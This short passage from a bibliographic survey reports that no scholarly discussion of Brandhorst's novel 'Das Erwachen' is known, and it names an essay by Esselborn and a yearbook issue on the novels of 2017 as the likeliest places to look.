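There is no known scholarly discussion of *Das Erwachen* itself. The contents pages of Wylutzki and Kettlitz, an issue whose main theme is AI, list an essay on the American thriller writer Daniel Suarez but none on Brandhorst. Esselborn's essay is the most likely place for a mention, and the yearbook's issue on the novels of 2017 would be the next to check.
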